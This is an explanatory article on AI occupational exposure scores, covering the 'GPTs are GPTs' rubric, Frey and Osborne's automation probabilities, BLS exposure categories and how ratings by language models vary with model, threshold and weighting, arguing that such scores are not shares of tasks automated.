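# Why AI exposure scores are not shares of tasks automated

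## What an exposure score says and what an automation share says

An AI exposure score measures how much a task or occupation overlaps with what AI can do. Researchers use these scores to estimate which jobs AI might change before any change appears in employment statistics. The best-known figures come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *GPTs are GPTs*, estimated that language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could affect at least 10% of the tasks of about 80% of US workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19%.

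An automation share, unlike an exposure score, is the fraction of tasks, weighted by time or economic value, that AI does (or could do) without a person doing them. The two are easy to confuse because both usually appear as percentages of tasks. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) present their own exposure index and say its main ethical risk is that people may read it as a forecast of displacement.

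### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Exposure scores and automation shares both rest on the task approach in labour economics. *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (Autor, 2013) defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output" and a skill as a worker's capability for performing tasks. An occupation is a bundle of tasks. In the task approach, either a worker or a machine can perform a given task, and the employer assigns it to whichever does it at lower cost. Older economic models gave workers and machines fixed, separate roles in production.

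Autor's example is the airport check-in counter. Machines took over printing boarding passes and assigning seats, which gate agents used to do. Computers also let the agents find alternate flights and issue new tickets faster. So the same technology replaced agents in some tasks and sped them up in others.

Whether a firm automates a task depends on the cost of labour as well as on what machines can do. Nissan used robots extensively in its Japanese factories but far less in India, where wages were about a tenth as high. Autor observes that the robots were probably just as capable in both countries, but Indian labour was cheap enough to keep people on the assembly line.

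*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of this literature, separates two kinds of effect. Better software may help an accountant do the same tasks faster, which economists call a change on the intensive margin. Changes on the extensive margin include an AI system answering customer inquiries that human agents used to answer, and people taking on new tasks such as app development. An automation share counts only tasks that pass from people to machines, while many exposure scores also count faster work like the accountant's.

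### From task scores to national figures

Most researchers who score tasks take their list from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks, activities and abilities each involves. Version 30.2, from February 2026, covers 923 occupations, and its *Task Statements* file has 18,796 rows, each pairing an occupation with one task. The August 2026 release has 18,838 rows. The entries are short descriptions, such as online merchants sending e-mail confirmation of completed transactions, gambling cage workers cashing checks for patrons, and acute care nurses setting up and monitoring ventilators and catheters.

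O*NET also asks people in each occupation and occupational experts to rate how important, relevant and frequent each task is. A task with a relevance of at least 67% and a mean importance of at least 3.0 counts as "core", and the rest are "supplemental". The ratings cover 911 occupations, according to O*NET's *Task Ratings* documentation. None of the three scales measures how many hours a task takes, so researchers have to estimate that.

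To get from tasks to an occupation, researchers take a weighted average. If $s_i$ is the score of task $i$ and $w_i$ its weight, with the weights adding up to one, the occupation's score is

$$E = \sum_i w_i s_i.$$

A hypothetical job has four tasks, two of which score 1 and two of which score 0. If every task counts equally, the job scores 0.5. Weighting by hours instead gives 0.2 if the two exposed tasks take up only 8 hours of a 40-hour week. Averaging the scores of different occupations, weighted by the number of people in each, gives a figure for an industry or a whole economy.

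Some headline figures, such as the 80% and 19% of Eloundou and colleagues, are percentages of workers whose occupations pass a cut-off, not average scores. From the same ratings, Eloundou and colleagues also estimate that a language model alone could substantially speed up about 15% of all US tasks, and that additional software would raise this to between 47% and 56%. None of these figures is an automation share. Mouchel and colleagues likewise report that one version of their index averages 0.245 across occupations, while 23% of US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5.

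The task list has weaknesses that affect an automation share as much as an exposure score. Autor points out that an occupation-level description hides how different the work of two people with the same job title may be. The description also goes out of date as jobs change. Eloundou and colleagues raise the more basic doubt of whether task lists validly represent how people do most of the work in an occupation. If not, they write, their exposure analysis "would largely be invalidated".

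### Exposure without automation

Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed if access to a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half at equal quality. If a model does this for every task in a job, but a person still does each one, the job's exposure is 100% and its automation share is zero. The employer may then hire fewer people or sell more of what they produce, but the automation share stays at zero because people still do every task.

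The results of economic growth and AI takeoff models depend on whether people or machines do the work, so these models require the automation share. A takeoff model estimates how fast AI goes from doing some cognitive work to doing all of it. For example, Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. In such models people are scarce, while a growing economy can keep adding machines. If AI halves the time of every task, the same workforce can produce up to twice as much, but any further increase requires more people or another speed-up. If AI does the tasks by itself, adding computers raises output without adding workers, and some of that output can pay for more computers. The most dramatic results in the growth literature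 come from this second case. In the models that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review, labour's share of income collapses only if machines can eventually do every job, and growth becomes explosive once they also do the research. A score of 100% on the time-halving test would not be enough for either result.

### Five ways in which the numbers can differ

A task may get a high exposure score because AI could help a person do it, because it resembles something in an AI patent, or because people bring it to a chatbot. It counts toward an automation share only if AI does it, or could do it, in place of a person. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) separates the two by using two labels. A task is labelled exposed if available technology can "perform, transform, or materially reorganise" a nontrivial share of its core. Only exposed tasks get a second label for the effect on labour, and those where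 the effect is purely substitution form a separate, narrower category. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) derives an exposure measure from queries to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but rejects the fraction of queries linked to a job as a proxy for the fraction of its tasks that AI can do. Queries are very unevenly spread across tasks, so a large volume may come from only a few tasks.

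An automation share is a fraction, so 0.5 means half of the work. Exposure scores may be fractions too, but many are ranks or indices. A rank gives only the order of occupations, and the top one stays at the top whether AI can do 5% of its work or 95%. An index can mislead less obviously, because different mixes of tasks can produce the same score. The main index of Eloundou and colleagues gives half a point to a task that AI could speed up only with additional software. An occupation therefore scores 0.5 if every task gets half a point, or if half the tasks get a full point and the rest get nothing. Mouchel and colleagues use the same scale and state that their index "is not the share of an occupation that will be automated".

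O*NET doesn't record how many hours workers spend on each task, so each research team has to find another way to weight tasks. Eloundou and colleagues give core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. They acknowledge that ignoring finer differences in importance has odd results, such as a reasonably high score for barbers. Mouchel and colleagues estimate shares of working time from the frequency ratings. A growth model generally needs weights based on economic value, which is usually estimated from wages. A time-weighted score counts an hour of a surgeon's work the same as an hour of a filing clerk's, even though they contribute very different amounts to measured output.

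Studies based on O*NET usually cover both physical and office work, whereas Davidson's percentages refer only to cognitive tasks. The choice of denominator can change a figure a great deal. If cognitive tasks made up 60% of all work by value, and AI could do half of them by value, the automation share would be 50% of cognitive work but 30% of all work. Any fixed list of tasks also leaves some work out. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, note that O*NET has no separate category for data workers, whose labour AI systems depend on. And when a firm reorganises around a new technology, some tasks disappear. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, the score for such a task is little guide to what happens to the worker who used to do it.

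An exposure score and an automation share both depend on the date and the AI system they refer to. When Eloundou and colleagues collected their ratings, the publicly available models they referred to belonged to the GPT-3.5 family, and their rubric covered what those models could do alone or with software built around them. For their 2026 index, Mouchel and colleagues specified a much more capable system, an agent that can plan, browse the web and work in ordinary office software. The older ratings are still widely used, and Lund and colleagues complain that people who cite them often leave out the limitations stated in the original paper. For automation shares, the share of tasks AI does now, the share it could do now and the share it could do with ten times the computing power are three different numbers, and takeoff models are mostly about the last kind.

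*Labor Market Impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, Anthropic, 2026) compares two exposure figures for computer and mathematical occupations in the United States. Exposure is 94% by the 2023 ratings and 33% by the paper's own measure, which is based on how people use Claude at work. The lower figure is not the automation share, because it gives half weight to tasks on which people work together with Claude and leaves out all use of other companies' models.

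### The four families of measure

There are four main kinds of exposure measures. In task ratings, people or language models judge each task against a written test, such as whether AI could halve the time it takes. Patent-text scores compare the wording of AI patents with the wording of task descriptions. Ability mapping links applications of AI, such as image recognition, to the human abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation. Usage measures match records of what people do with AI systems to tasks.

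Reading any of these as an automation share can overstate or understate how much work is automated. Mouchel and colleagues suspect that the 2023 ratings' 48% exposure for general pediatricians is too high even as a measure of where AI can help, and the share of their work that AI could do alone would presumably be lower still. They see the opposite problem for legal professionals in usage data from a single platform, because Claude's traffic misses lawyers who rely on specialised legal services, however much of their work those services handle. A single score can also contain both errors, since a 2023 rating may give full credit to a task that AI only speeds up and none to a task that a 2026 AI agent can finish without help.

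## Scores from ratings of tasks by people and language models

The most widely used task ratings date from 2023, but researchers began rating jobs for automation about ten years earlier. At first, they judged whether machines could replace workers in whole occupations. Later ratings apply to single tasks, and a task can score highly even if AI only helps a person do it.

### Frey and Osborne's 47%

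Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of computerisation. They and a group of machine learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations by hand. They read O\*NET's task list and job description for each one and decided whether the tasks could be "sufficiently specified, conditional on the availability of big data", for state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment to do them. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, and a 0 if not. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

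A statistical classifier then extended the labels to 702 occupations. Its inputs were nine O\*NET variables, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation, which stood for the three things Frey and Osborne thought machines would find hardest: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. From these variables the classifier computes a number $f$ for each occupation and converts it into a probability:

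$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}.$$

The more an occupation resembles the ones that the researchers labelled 1, the higher its $f$. To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the 70 labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this with a hundred random splits. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, the classifier gave the one labelled 1 the higher $f$ about 89% of the time. This shows only that the classifier can use the nine variables to reproduce the researchers' own judgments. Nobody could yet compare those judgments with jobs that machines had taken over.

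Frey and Osborne classed an occupation as high risk if its probability of automation was above 0.7 and as low risk if it was below 0.3. The high-risk group held 47% of US employment in 2010, the medium-risk group 19% and the low-risk group 33%. The 47% is therefore the share of workers in occupations above the 0.7 cutoff, and a worker in an occupation with a probability of 0.71 counts as much towards it as a worker in one with 0.99. The expected share of fully automatable jobs would be the average probability over all workers, which could be anywhere from about 39% to 70% given the three published shares.

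The labels are closer to measuring automation than most later ratings, because a 1 means that machines could do the work in people's place. But an occupation gets a 1 only if machines could do all of its tasks. If machines could do 90% of the tasks in every occupation, the automation share would be 90% (with tasks weighted equally), but every occupation would get a 0. Frey and Osborne acknowledge that their estimates miss cases in which computers take over some tasks and free workers for others. They also left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. They describe the high-risk jobs as automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and write, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated."

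Economists still use the probabilities. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), for example, combines them with scores based on use of Microsoft's Copilot assistant to study how occupations fared between 2019 and 2024.

### Suitability for machine learning

From 2017, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and colleagues developed a rubric for rating the "suitability for machine learning" of the activities that make up a job. Eloundou and colleagues based their own method mainly on this rubric and compared the two sets of scores across 750 occupations. The suitability scores run only from 2.60 to 3.55, and half of the occupations score between 2.84 and 3.12. These are points on an index, so a score of 3.1 doesn't correspond to any percentage of tasks. An activity may also suit machine learning whether the resulting software would replace the worker or assist them.

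Occupations with higher suitability scores tend to have higher scores for exposure to language models. With pay and several other measures held constant, going from the lowest suitability score to the highest is associated with an increase of about 0.19 in human-rated exposure, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Frey and Osborne's probabilities have a weak negative relationship with the new scores in the same comparison. Frey and Osborne expected science occupations to be hard to automate because they require so much creative intelligence, and gave mathematicians as their example. Ten years later, human raters judged that a language model with suitable software could speed up every task on the mathematicians' list. Frey and Osborne also found that the probability of computerisation fell as wages rose, whereas Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure tended to rise with wages. Both the technology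 and the question had changed between the two studies.

### The 2023 rubric

Eloundou and colleagues used a version of O\*NET with 19,265 tasks and 2,087 "detailed work activities", more general descriptions that several occupations can share. Raters had to imagine a worker of average expertise with access to OpenAI's most powerful language model. The instructions described a model that takes in and produces text, can handle 2,000 words of context, and knows no facts from the past year unless the user supplies them. The worker also has ordinary laptop accessories such as a microphone, and any software or computer hardware the task description mentions, but no other physical tools.

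Each task or activity then got one of four labels.

| Label | When a rater assigns it | Examples from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | The model can't cut the time by half at equal quality, or the task needs a high degree of human interaction | Cleaning or repairing equipment; in-person demonstrations |
| E1, direct exposure | The model alone can cut the time by at least half | Translating text; editing code; summarising medium-length documents |
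| E2, exposure through software | The model alone may not be enough, but software built on it could cut the time by half | Searching a firm's internal data; suggesting live replies to customer service agents |
| E3, exposure through images | The model plus a system for viewing and creating images would save significant time | Reading text from PDFs; editing digital images |

Equal quality means that the person who receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. The software for E2 did not have to exist, as long as the rater found it "easy to imagine". Eloundou and colleagues kept E3 separate to make labelling easier and merged it with E2 in all their analyses, so E2 includes E3 from here on.

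"GPTs are GPTs" calls its 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". The researchers set it fairly high because they expected savings in real workplaces to be smaller than the raters' estimates. In their own trial labelling, passing the threshold corresponded closely to whether a language model or software built on it could do the core of a task or nearly all of it. This is the paper's best reason for treating exposure as close to automation, but a person would still have to do the rest of the task, so the number of people would still limit how much got done.

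Human raters mainly labelled work activities, and each activity's label carried over to the tasks under it. Eloundou and colleagues labelled the clearly physical activities themselves. Contractors who had reviewed GPT models' output for OpenAI labelled the rest, along with a subset of the tasks. These contractors knew the technology well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, and they mostly couldn't see which occupation an activity belonged to. Gambling cage workers who cash checks and online merchants who e-mail order confirmations both come under "Execute sales or other financial transactions", even though a cage worker has to be at the counter and a merchant needs only a computer.

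Eloundou and colleagues had an early version of GPT-4 rate every pairing of task and occupation. They slightly modified the rubric in its prompt so that its ratings would agree better with a sample of human labels. The model's agreement with people is therefore partly a result of this adjustment.

The assumption about context length soon became outdated. In 2023, summarising a document of more than 2,000 words counted as E2 because it needed extra software. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) reuses much of the same prompt but assumes a model that can process 128,000 tokens, or word fragments, at once.

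### Alpha, beta and zeta

Let $e_1$ be the weighted share of an occupation's tasks with the label E1, and $e_2$ the share with the label E2, with core tasks again counting double. Eloundou and colleagues compute three totals:

$$\alpha = e_1, \qquad \beta = e_1 + 0.5\,e_2, \qquad \zeta = e_1 + e_2.$$

Suppose a hypothetical job has ten equally weighted tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0. Its alpha is 0.2, its beta 0.4 and its zeta 0.6. Alpha and zeta are true shares of tasks, counting those that pass the time-halving test. Beta is always the midpoint between them. Eloundou and colleagues gave E2 tasks half credit to allow for the investment that extra software requires, and a different weight would produce a different beta from the same labels.

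These are the averages across occupations:

| Total | Human raters | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Beta | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Zeta | 0.46 | 0.55 |

By the human ratings, a language model alone would substantially speed up 14% of the tasks in an average occupation, and another 32% would need additional software for the same speedup. About 70% of zeta therefore depended on software that raters could imagine in 2023 but that might not have existed.

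Scores also vary widely around the averages. Human raters gave 15 occupations a zeta of 100%, including tax preparers and web designers, and GPT-4 gave the same score to 86, including accountants and legal secretaries. Neither the human raters nor GPT-4 rated any task as exposed in 34 occupations, such as dishwashers, roofers' helpers and stonemasons.

### What the 80% and the 19% count

Both headline figures use beta. About 80% of workers are in occupations with a beta of at least 0.1, and about 19% are in occupations with a beta of at least 0.5. A job with ten equally weighted tasks reaches 0.1 if one of them is E1 or two are E2. A secretary and a plumber could both be among the 80%, even if AI could speed up most of the secretary's work and only the plumber's invoicing.

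The 19% depends heavily on the half credit. Eloundou and colleagues report that, by the human ratings, 3% of workers have more than half of their tasks exposed if software doesn't count, and up to 49% do if it counts in full. The abstract of the version published in *Science* in 2024 gives different figures, roughly 1.8% of jobs for language models with simple interfaces and just over 46% once current and likely future software counts as well. These percentages don't contradict each other, because they are based on different rules for E2 tasks or different versions of the analysis.

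The gap between 1.8% and 46% shows how much the result depends on software. Even the higher figure isn't an upper limit on automation, since AI may have become capable of some tasks labeled E0 after 2023.

### How well the raters agree

Eloundou and colleagues compared the human and GPT-4 labels for each task. For alpha, which depends only on whether a task is E1, the two agreed on 80.8% of tasks, but their correlation was just 0.22, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

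The two results fit together because E1 labels are rare. People gave the label to about 15% of tasks and GPT-4 to about 14%. Two raters who handed it out at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time:

$$0.15 \times 0.14 + 0.85 \times 0.86 \approx 0.75.$$

Nearly all of that agreement would come from tasks that neither labeled E1. A rater who never used E1 would match the human labels on 85% of tasks, more than GPT-4 did.

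A rough calculation from the published percentages shows that, of every hundred tasks, people labelled 15 E1 and GPT-4 labelled 14, but only about 5 received the label from both. They agreed on 81 tasks, but 76 of those were tasks that neither labelled E1. GPT-4 therefore picked out only about a third of the tasks that people considered directly exposed. The average alpha is 0.14 for both, but this is not evidence that people and GPT-4 chose the same tasks. Their lists of the five occupations with the highest alpha share no occupations. Interpreters and survey researchers top the human list, while mathematicians and correspondence clerks top GPT-4's.

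Zeta is more reliable than alpha. People and GPT-4 agreed on 82.1% of tasks, hardly more than for alpha, but the correlation was higher, at 0.65. Both rated around half of all tasks as exposed, so random labels would have agreed only about 50% of the time. People and GPT-4 evidently agreed more reliably on whether AI could help at all than on whether a chatbot was enough. For beta, where the exact label matters, they agreed on 65.6% of tasks, with a correlation of 0.59. Scores for whole occupations match better than scores for single tasks, presumably because some disagreements cancel out.

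Agreement between the human and model ratings would not prove them right. Eloundou and colleagues treat neither set as the ground truth, and they say that good labels would require raters who do the jobs or know them in depth. They noticed that the raters tended to get stuck on tasks where many people would have to change their habits, such as meetings; tasks where a rule or norm calls for human judgment, such as counselling; and tasks that existing technology can automate.

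### Prescribing medicine and booking tables

A worked example that Eloundou and colleagues gave their raters shows how a task can be exposed without being automated. The task is an allergist's prescribing of medication such as antihistamines and antibiotics. They gave E2 as the correct label because the model can suggest diagnoses and write prescriptions and case notes, but they noted that a person still has to make the final decision using their own judgment and knowledge.

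Prescribing therefore adds a full point to zeta and half a point to beta, but it adds nothing to an automation share as long as a doctor has to decide, however little time the decision takes. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) uses a rewritten version of the rubric that puts all "credential-bound decisions" in E0. A rater using that version would presumably give prescribing no credit, although the model would be just as useful to the doctor.

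The other example, scheduling dining reservations, is also labeled E2. According to the explanation, booking services such as Resy already automate this task, and it's unclear what a language model would add. The reason given for the label is that someone could build software that lets a user ask the model to book a table through Resy.

In this case, software can already do the job without a language model. A restaurant that takes all of its bookings online has almost no booking work left for AI to automate, so treating the task's E2 label as new automation in a growth model would count the same change twice. A restaurant that still takes bookings by phone has more to gain, but the task has the same label at both restaurants.

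### Exposure and full automation

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They define exposure as a proxy for economic impact "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects". Beneath their list of the most exposed occupations, they add that a high score "does not necessarily suggest that their tasks can be fully automated". They also note that some tasks have to come before others and that AI may be able to do only some of the sub-tasks within a task.

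People who use the ratings often drop the distinction between exposure and automation. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* explains at length that exposure need not lead to displacement, but its table of measures describes the GPT task ratings as the "Share of job tasks LLM can fully automate". The problem is older than language models. According to Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation*, much of the literature fails to distinguish between technology that performs a task, technology that makes a worker more productive at it, and technology that lowers the skill it requires.

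One remedy is to rate automation on its own scale. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026) use a scale from T0 to T4, parts of which appear in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026). At T0, AI can't do any meaningful part of the task, typically because the work is highly physical or deeply emotional or because the law restricts it. At T3, AI can do 80–100% of the task at high quality, but a person has to oversee it for reasons such as liability, trust or the risk of a rare catastrophe. T4 is the only level at which AI can do the whole task without routine oversight and without people being liable for its errors.

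Prescribing medicine would probably be T3 at most under these definitions. A weighted count of only T4 tasks would come much closer to an automation share than alpha, beta or zeta does. But it would measure what AI could do under current rules, not technical ability alone, because a law that requires a person to remain responsible can keep a task at T3 no matter how good the AI becomes.

Wan and colleagues use the scale instead to estimate how much time AI could save. They call a task highly exposed if the saving is at least 50%, which puts T3 and T4 tasks in the same group and removes the scale's distinction between tasks that need a person and tasks that don't. Such changes may have little effect on how tasks or jobs are ranked. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger report an $R^2$ of 0.76 between their measure and that of Eloundou and colleagues, so either one accounts for about three quarters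 of the variation in the other. But two measures can produce similar rankings and still give very different estimates of how much work AI could do alone.

Wan and colleagues also tried a more detailed method, in which a language model acted as a worker, broke a task into steps, and estimated how long each step takes now and how much of that time a chatbot would save. They ran this simulation three times per task and took the median. For the restaurant host's task of receiving and recording reservations, the estimated saving was 80–100% with the T0–T4 rubric and 0–25% with the simulation. In the simulation, a chatbot without a connection to the restaurant's systems could do little to help with steps such as updating the waiting list and calling people back.

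In 46.6% of the 857 occupations, the simulation found that AI could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of the tasks, compared with 68.7% by the rubric. Physical work was the most common obstacle, but privacy rules and proprietary systems also limited what AI could do on many tasks. The lower figure may not be the better guide to automation, because the simulation covers only chatbots and leaves out AI agents that can log in to the booking system and update the waiting list themselves. The times and savings are also a language model's estimates, and nobody has measured them with real workers.

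Three of the four people who wrote *GPTs are GPTs* worked at OpenAI, which now calls exposure by itself "too blunt a measure" for predicting which jobs will face disruption soon. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* adds other factors and puts 18% of US jobs at relatively higher short-term risk of automation. This happens to be close to the 19% from 2023, but it is the share of jobs in a risk group, while the 19% is the share of workers whose occupations meet an exposure threshold.

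### The Bureau of Labor Statistics categories

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has also used exposure scores in preparing its ten-year employment projections for each occupation. It normally bases these projections on historical trends, but generative AI was too new to have left much of a trend. Staff therefore used scores that Felten and colleagues had published in 2021, and later the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, to identify the occupations that AI was most likely to affect. They then studied employment trends in those occupations.

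On 27 August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which assigns a category to each occupation. It combines five sources, some of them theoretical ratings and others records of how people use AI. The Bureau converts the scores in each source to percentile ranks, combines the ranks by taking medians, and uses a clustering method to sort the occupations into four groups.

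Ranks let researchers combine sources that use different scales, but they keep only the order of occupations. A category based on ranks can therefore show, for example, that paralegals are more exposed than roofers, but not how much of a paralegal's work AI could do or whether that amount has grown.

The Bureau states that a category describes an occupation's exposure relative to other occupations and does not imply an absolute "high" or "low" level. The category is "not a worker replacement estimate", nor is it a forecast of productivity or a probability that firms will adopt AI. It also does not separate automation from augmentation.

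The theoretical sources behind the categories assume AI capabilities from no later than mid-2023, three years before the categories were published. Most of the five sources focus on language and leave out image and video generation. The usage sources may overrepresent early adopters of particular AI models. All five treat an occupation as a set of independent parts, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges. If AI can do nine of a job's ten tasks, the score is therefore the same whether those nine depend on the tenth or the tenth hardly matters.

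## How far a rating depends on the rater, the date and the weights

Converting exposure scores to ranks, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does, keeps the order of occupations but discards the overall level of the scores. If one rater gives three jobs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and another gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the rankings are identical, but the second rater's average is half as high and only the first rater scores any job above 0.5. Real raters often differ in roughly this way. The level also depends on the threshold for time savings, how much credit a task gets for software that doesn't exist yet, and which AI system the raters had in mind. These differences matter more for growth and takeoff models, which use an automation share and so depend on the level, than for studies that only compare jobs.

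### The same rubric with different models

*How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) reports that when three newer models applied the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues to identical tasks, the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) names the models as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 and gives averages ranging from 0.14 to 0.51. The models agreed with each other on only 57% to 73% of task labels, which is similar to the agreement of about 66% between people and GPT-4 in 2023.

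Accounts of these results differ on what the range of 14% to 51% measures. *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an article from Yin's university, Northwestern, describes it as the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect. The article gives a separate range of 3% to 51% for the share of occupations at high risk. *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, Yin's column for the labour economics site IZA World of Labor, instead describes 14% to 51% as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure". The Northwestern description fits the averages that Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite. None of these figures is a share of work that AI could do without people.

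The models' ratings differed for some common jobs, such as accountants, whom Claude 4.5 rated as highly exposed and Gemini 2.5 rated much lower. According to Lund and colleagues, Yin and colleagues found that ratings differed most for supervisory jobs and jobs that combine mental and physical work, and were more stable for purely physical and purely linguistic work. Lund and colleagues suggest that raters have more room to differ on jobs that depend on judgment and relationships because a list of separate tasks describes those jobs poorly.

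Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, compared more models, using British data. They took 44 work activities from a national survey of workers and paired each one with all 25 occupation groups. Nine models from three companies rated the 1,100 pairs, using a time saving of 25% as the threshold instead of 50%. Each model assigned probabilities to the four exposure labels rather than choosing one, because a broad activity such as problem solving includes some work that AI can help with and some that it can't. Henseke and colleagues weighted the results by how important workers said each activity was in their jobs.

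Fewer than 0.1% of British jobs scored above 0.5 with one model as rater, compared with 38% with another. The average scores varied much less, from 0.29 to 0.46. Many jobs presumably score close to 0.5, so a modest shift in the average can move a large number of them past that threshold.

Changing the required time saving has a similar effect. When Henseke and colleagues raised it from 25% to 50% and kept the rest of the prompt the same, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%. The ranking of workers by exposure hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two versions. A newspaper could accurately report either 29% or 4% of jobs as "highly exposed", depending on a threshold that Henseke and colleagues call "necessarily arbitrary".

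### How well rankings agree

The usual reply to this criticism is that rankings are much more stable than levels, and data from Henseke and colleagues support it. Rank correlations between pairs of their nine models run from 0.74 to 0.92, with a median of 0.81. All nine models rank physical strength and physical stamina as the bottom two of the 44 activities. Three of the four top activities, which involve long documents and new knowledge, are in every model's top eight.

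Henseke and colleagues also varied one part of the rating process at a time and measured how much the ranking changed. A value of 1 in this table would mean that two ratings put the 1,100 pairs in the same order, even if their scores differed.

| What varies | Reliability of a single rating |
|---|---|
| Random seed, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.962 |
| Random seed, GPT-4o | 0.891 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.845 |
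| Version of the model, OpenAI | 0.841 |
| Version of the model, Google | 0.745 |
| Company that makes the model | 0.756 |

Running the same model again changes little. Moving to a different version of Google's model changes the ranking about as much as switching to another company's model. A researcher who replaces a model with its successor therefore can't assume the two are interchangeable.

Averaging the nine models raises the reliability of the ranking from 0.75 to 0.96. But reliability is different from accuracy. Simplifying the notation of Henseke and colleagues, the rating of activity $c$ by model $r$ is

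$$x_{cr} = g_c + b_c + d_{cr} + u_{cr},$$

where $g_c$ is the true exposure, $b_c$ is an error that all the models share, $d_{cr}$ is an error typical of one company or version, and $u_{cr}$ is whatever else is peculiar to that rating. Averaging over many models shrinks the last two terms and leaves $b_c$ untouched. A shared error is plausible because the models have probably learned from many of the same articles and papers about which jobs AI will affect. The nine ratings alone can't show whether such an error exists or how large it is.

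Averaging the scores of several models produces a single score but does not guarantee that it is right. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) averages eight models' scores for each task because the models "do not agree perfectly on absolute levels". A score of 0.5 in such an index could mean that all eight models gave the task 0.5, or that four gave it 0 and four gave it 1.

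Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found closer agreement with a different rubric. They asked how feasible it would be to train AI on each of 17,951 tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by attempting a task and getting a graded result. Occupation scores from their main model correlated at 0.971 and 0.965 with those from two others, and the three models' averages were also close, at 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100. The rubric probably helped, because any task that requires a body automatically scores 0, as 43.9% of tasks did, and the models agreed on this first step for more than 93% of tasks. The scores come from rating tasks on eight scales from 1 to 10, such as how easy the result is to verify, and rescaling the average. So despite the close agreement, an average of 29 doesn't mean that AI could learn 29% of tasks.

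Yin is less confident about rankings, saying in the Northwestern University article that the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other". The original rubric may explain part of the conflict with the British results. It requires a single label for each task, so a small difference in judgment can move a task from 0 to 0.5 or from 0.5 to 1. When Henseke and colleagues had one of their models use the original rubric, its ratings correlated at only 0.57 with the same model's probability ratings, lower than the correlation between any two of the nine models. The average rating also rose to 0.54, above that of all nine. Eloundou and colleagues had already found that a rubric's wording affects the ratings. When they gave GPT-4 two versions of their rubric, its labels for direct exposure agreed on 91.1% of tasks but correlated at only 0.611.

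Rankings also agree only when the measures cover roughly the same thing. The index of Henseke and colleagues has rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.80 with other measures of exposure to generative AI. Its correlation is 0.21 with older scores for suitability for machine learning and −0.58 with Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation. Lund and colleagues review a study by Frank and colleagues, which found that exposure scores from different methods were often weakly and sometimes negatively correlated.

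### When the rater changes a study's result

Economists mostly use exposure scores to test whether employment or pay has changed more in exposed occupations. Scores that are all too high or too low may not affect these comparisons much. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions, standardizes each exposure measure, so its coefficients refer to one standard deviation of exposure instead of one point, and doubling every score would not change them. Henseke and colleagues use percentile ranks for the same purpose.

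Standardising can't remove differences in the order or spacing of occupations. Yin and colleagues compared changes over time in more and less exposed groups, using each model's ratings in turn. The size of the estimated effect on individuals varied 2.4-fold. Differences in scale could explain some of that variation, since a model that gives consistently higher scores may produce a smaller effect per point. But multiplying all scores by the same positive number never changes the sign of an effect, so scale can't explain their county-level result, which changed from a statistically significant negative effect to an insignificant positive one depending on the model.

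Henseke and colleagues propose to run every analysis once per rater, report the full range, and include the disagreement in the margin of error. For the last step they borrow a formula that statisticians use for missing data. If $W$ is the average sampling variance of the nine estimates and $B$ is the variance between them, the total variance is

$$T = W + \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{9}\right)B.$$

Henseke and colleagues found that British hourly pay in more exposed occupations fell by about 2% after 2022, relative to pay in occupations about half the exposure ranking lower. The choice of rater hardly affected this estimate, which was negative for all nine models. Disagreement between raters made up only about 5% of the total variance. Henseke and colleagues don't attribute the decline to AI, because it began before ChatGPT.

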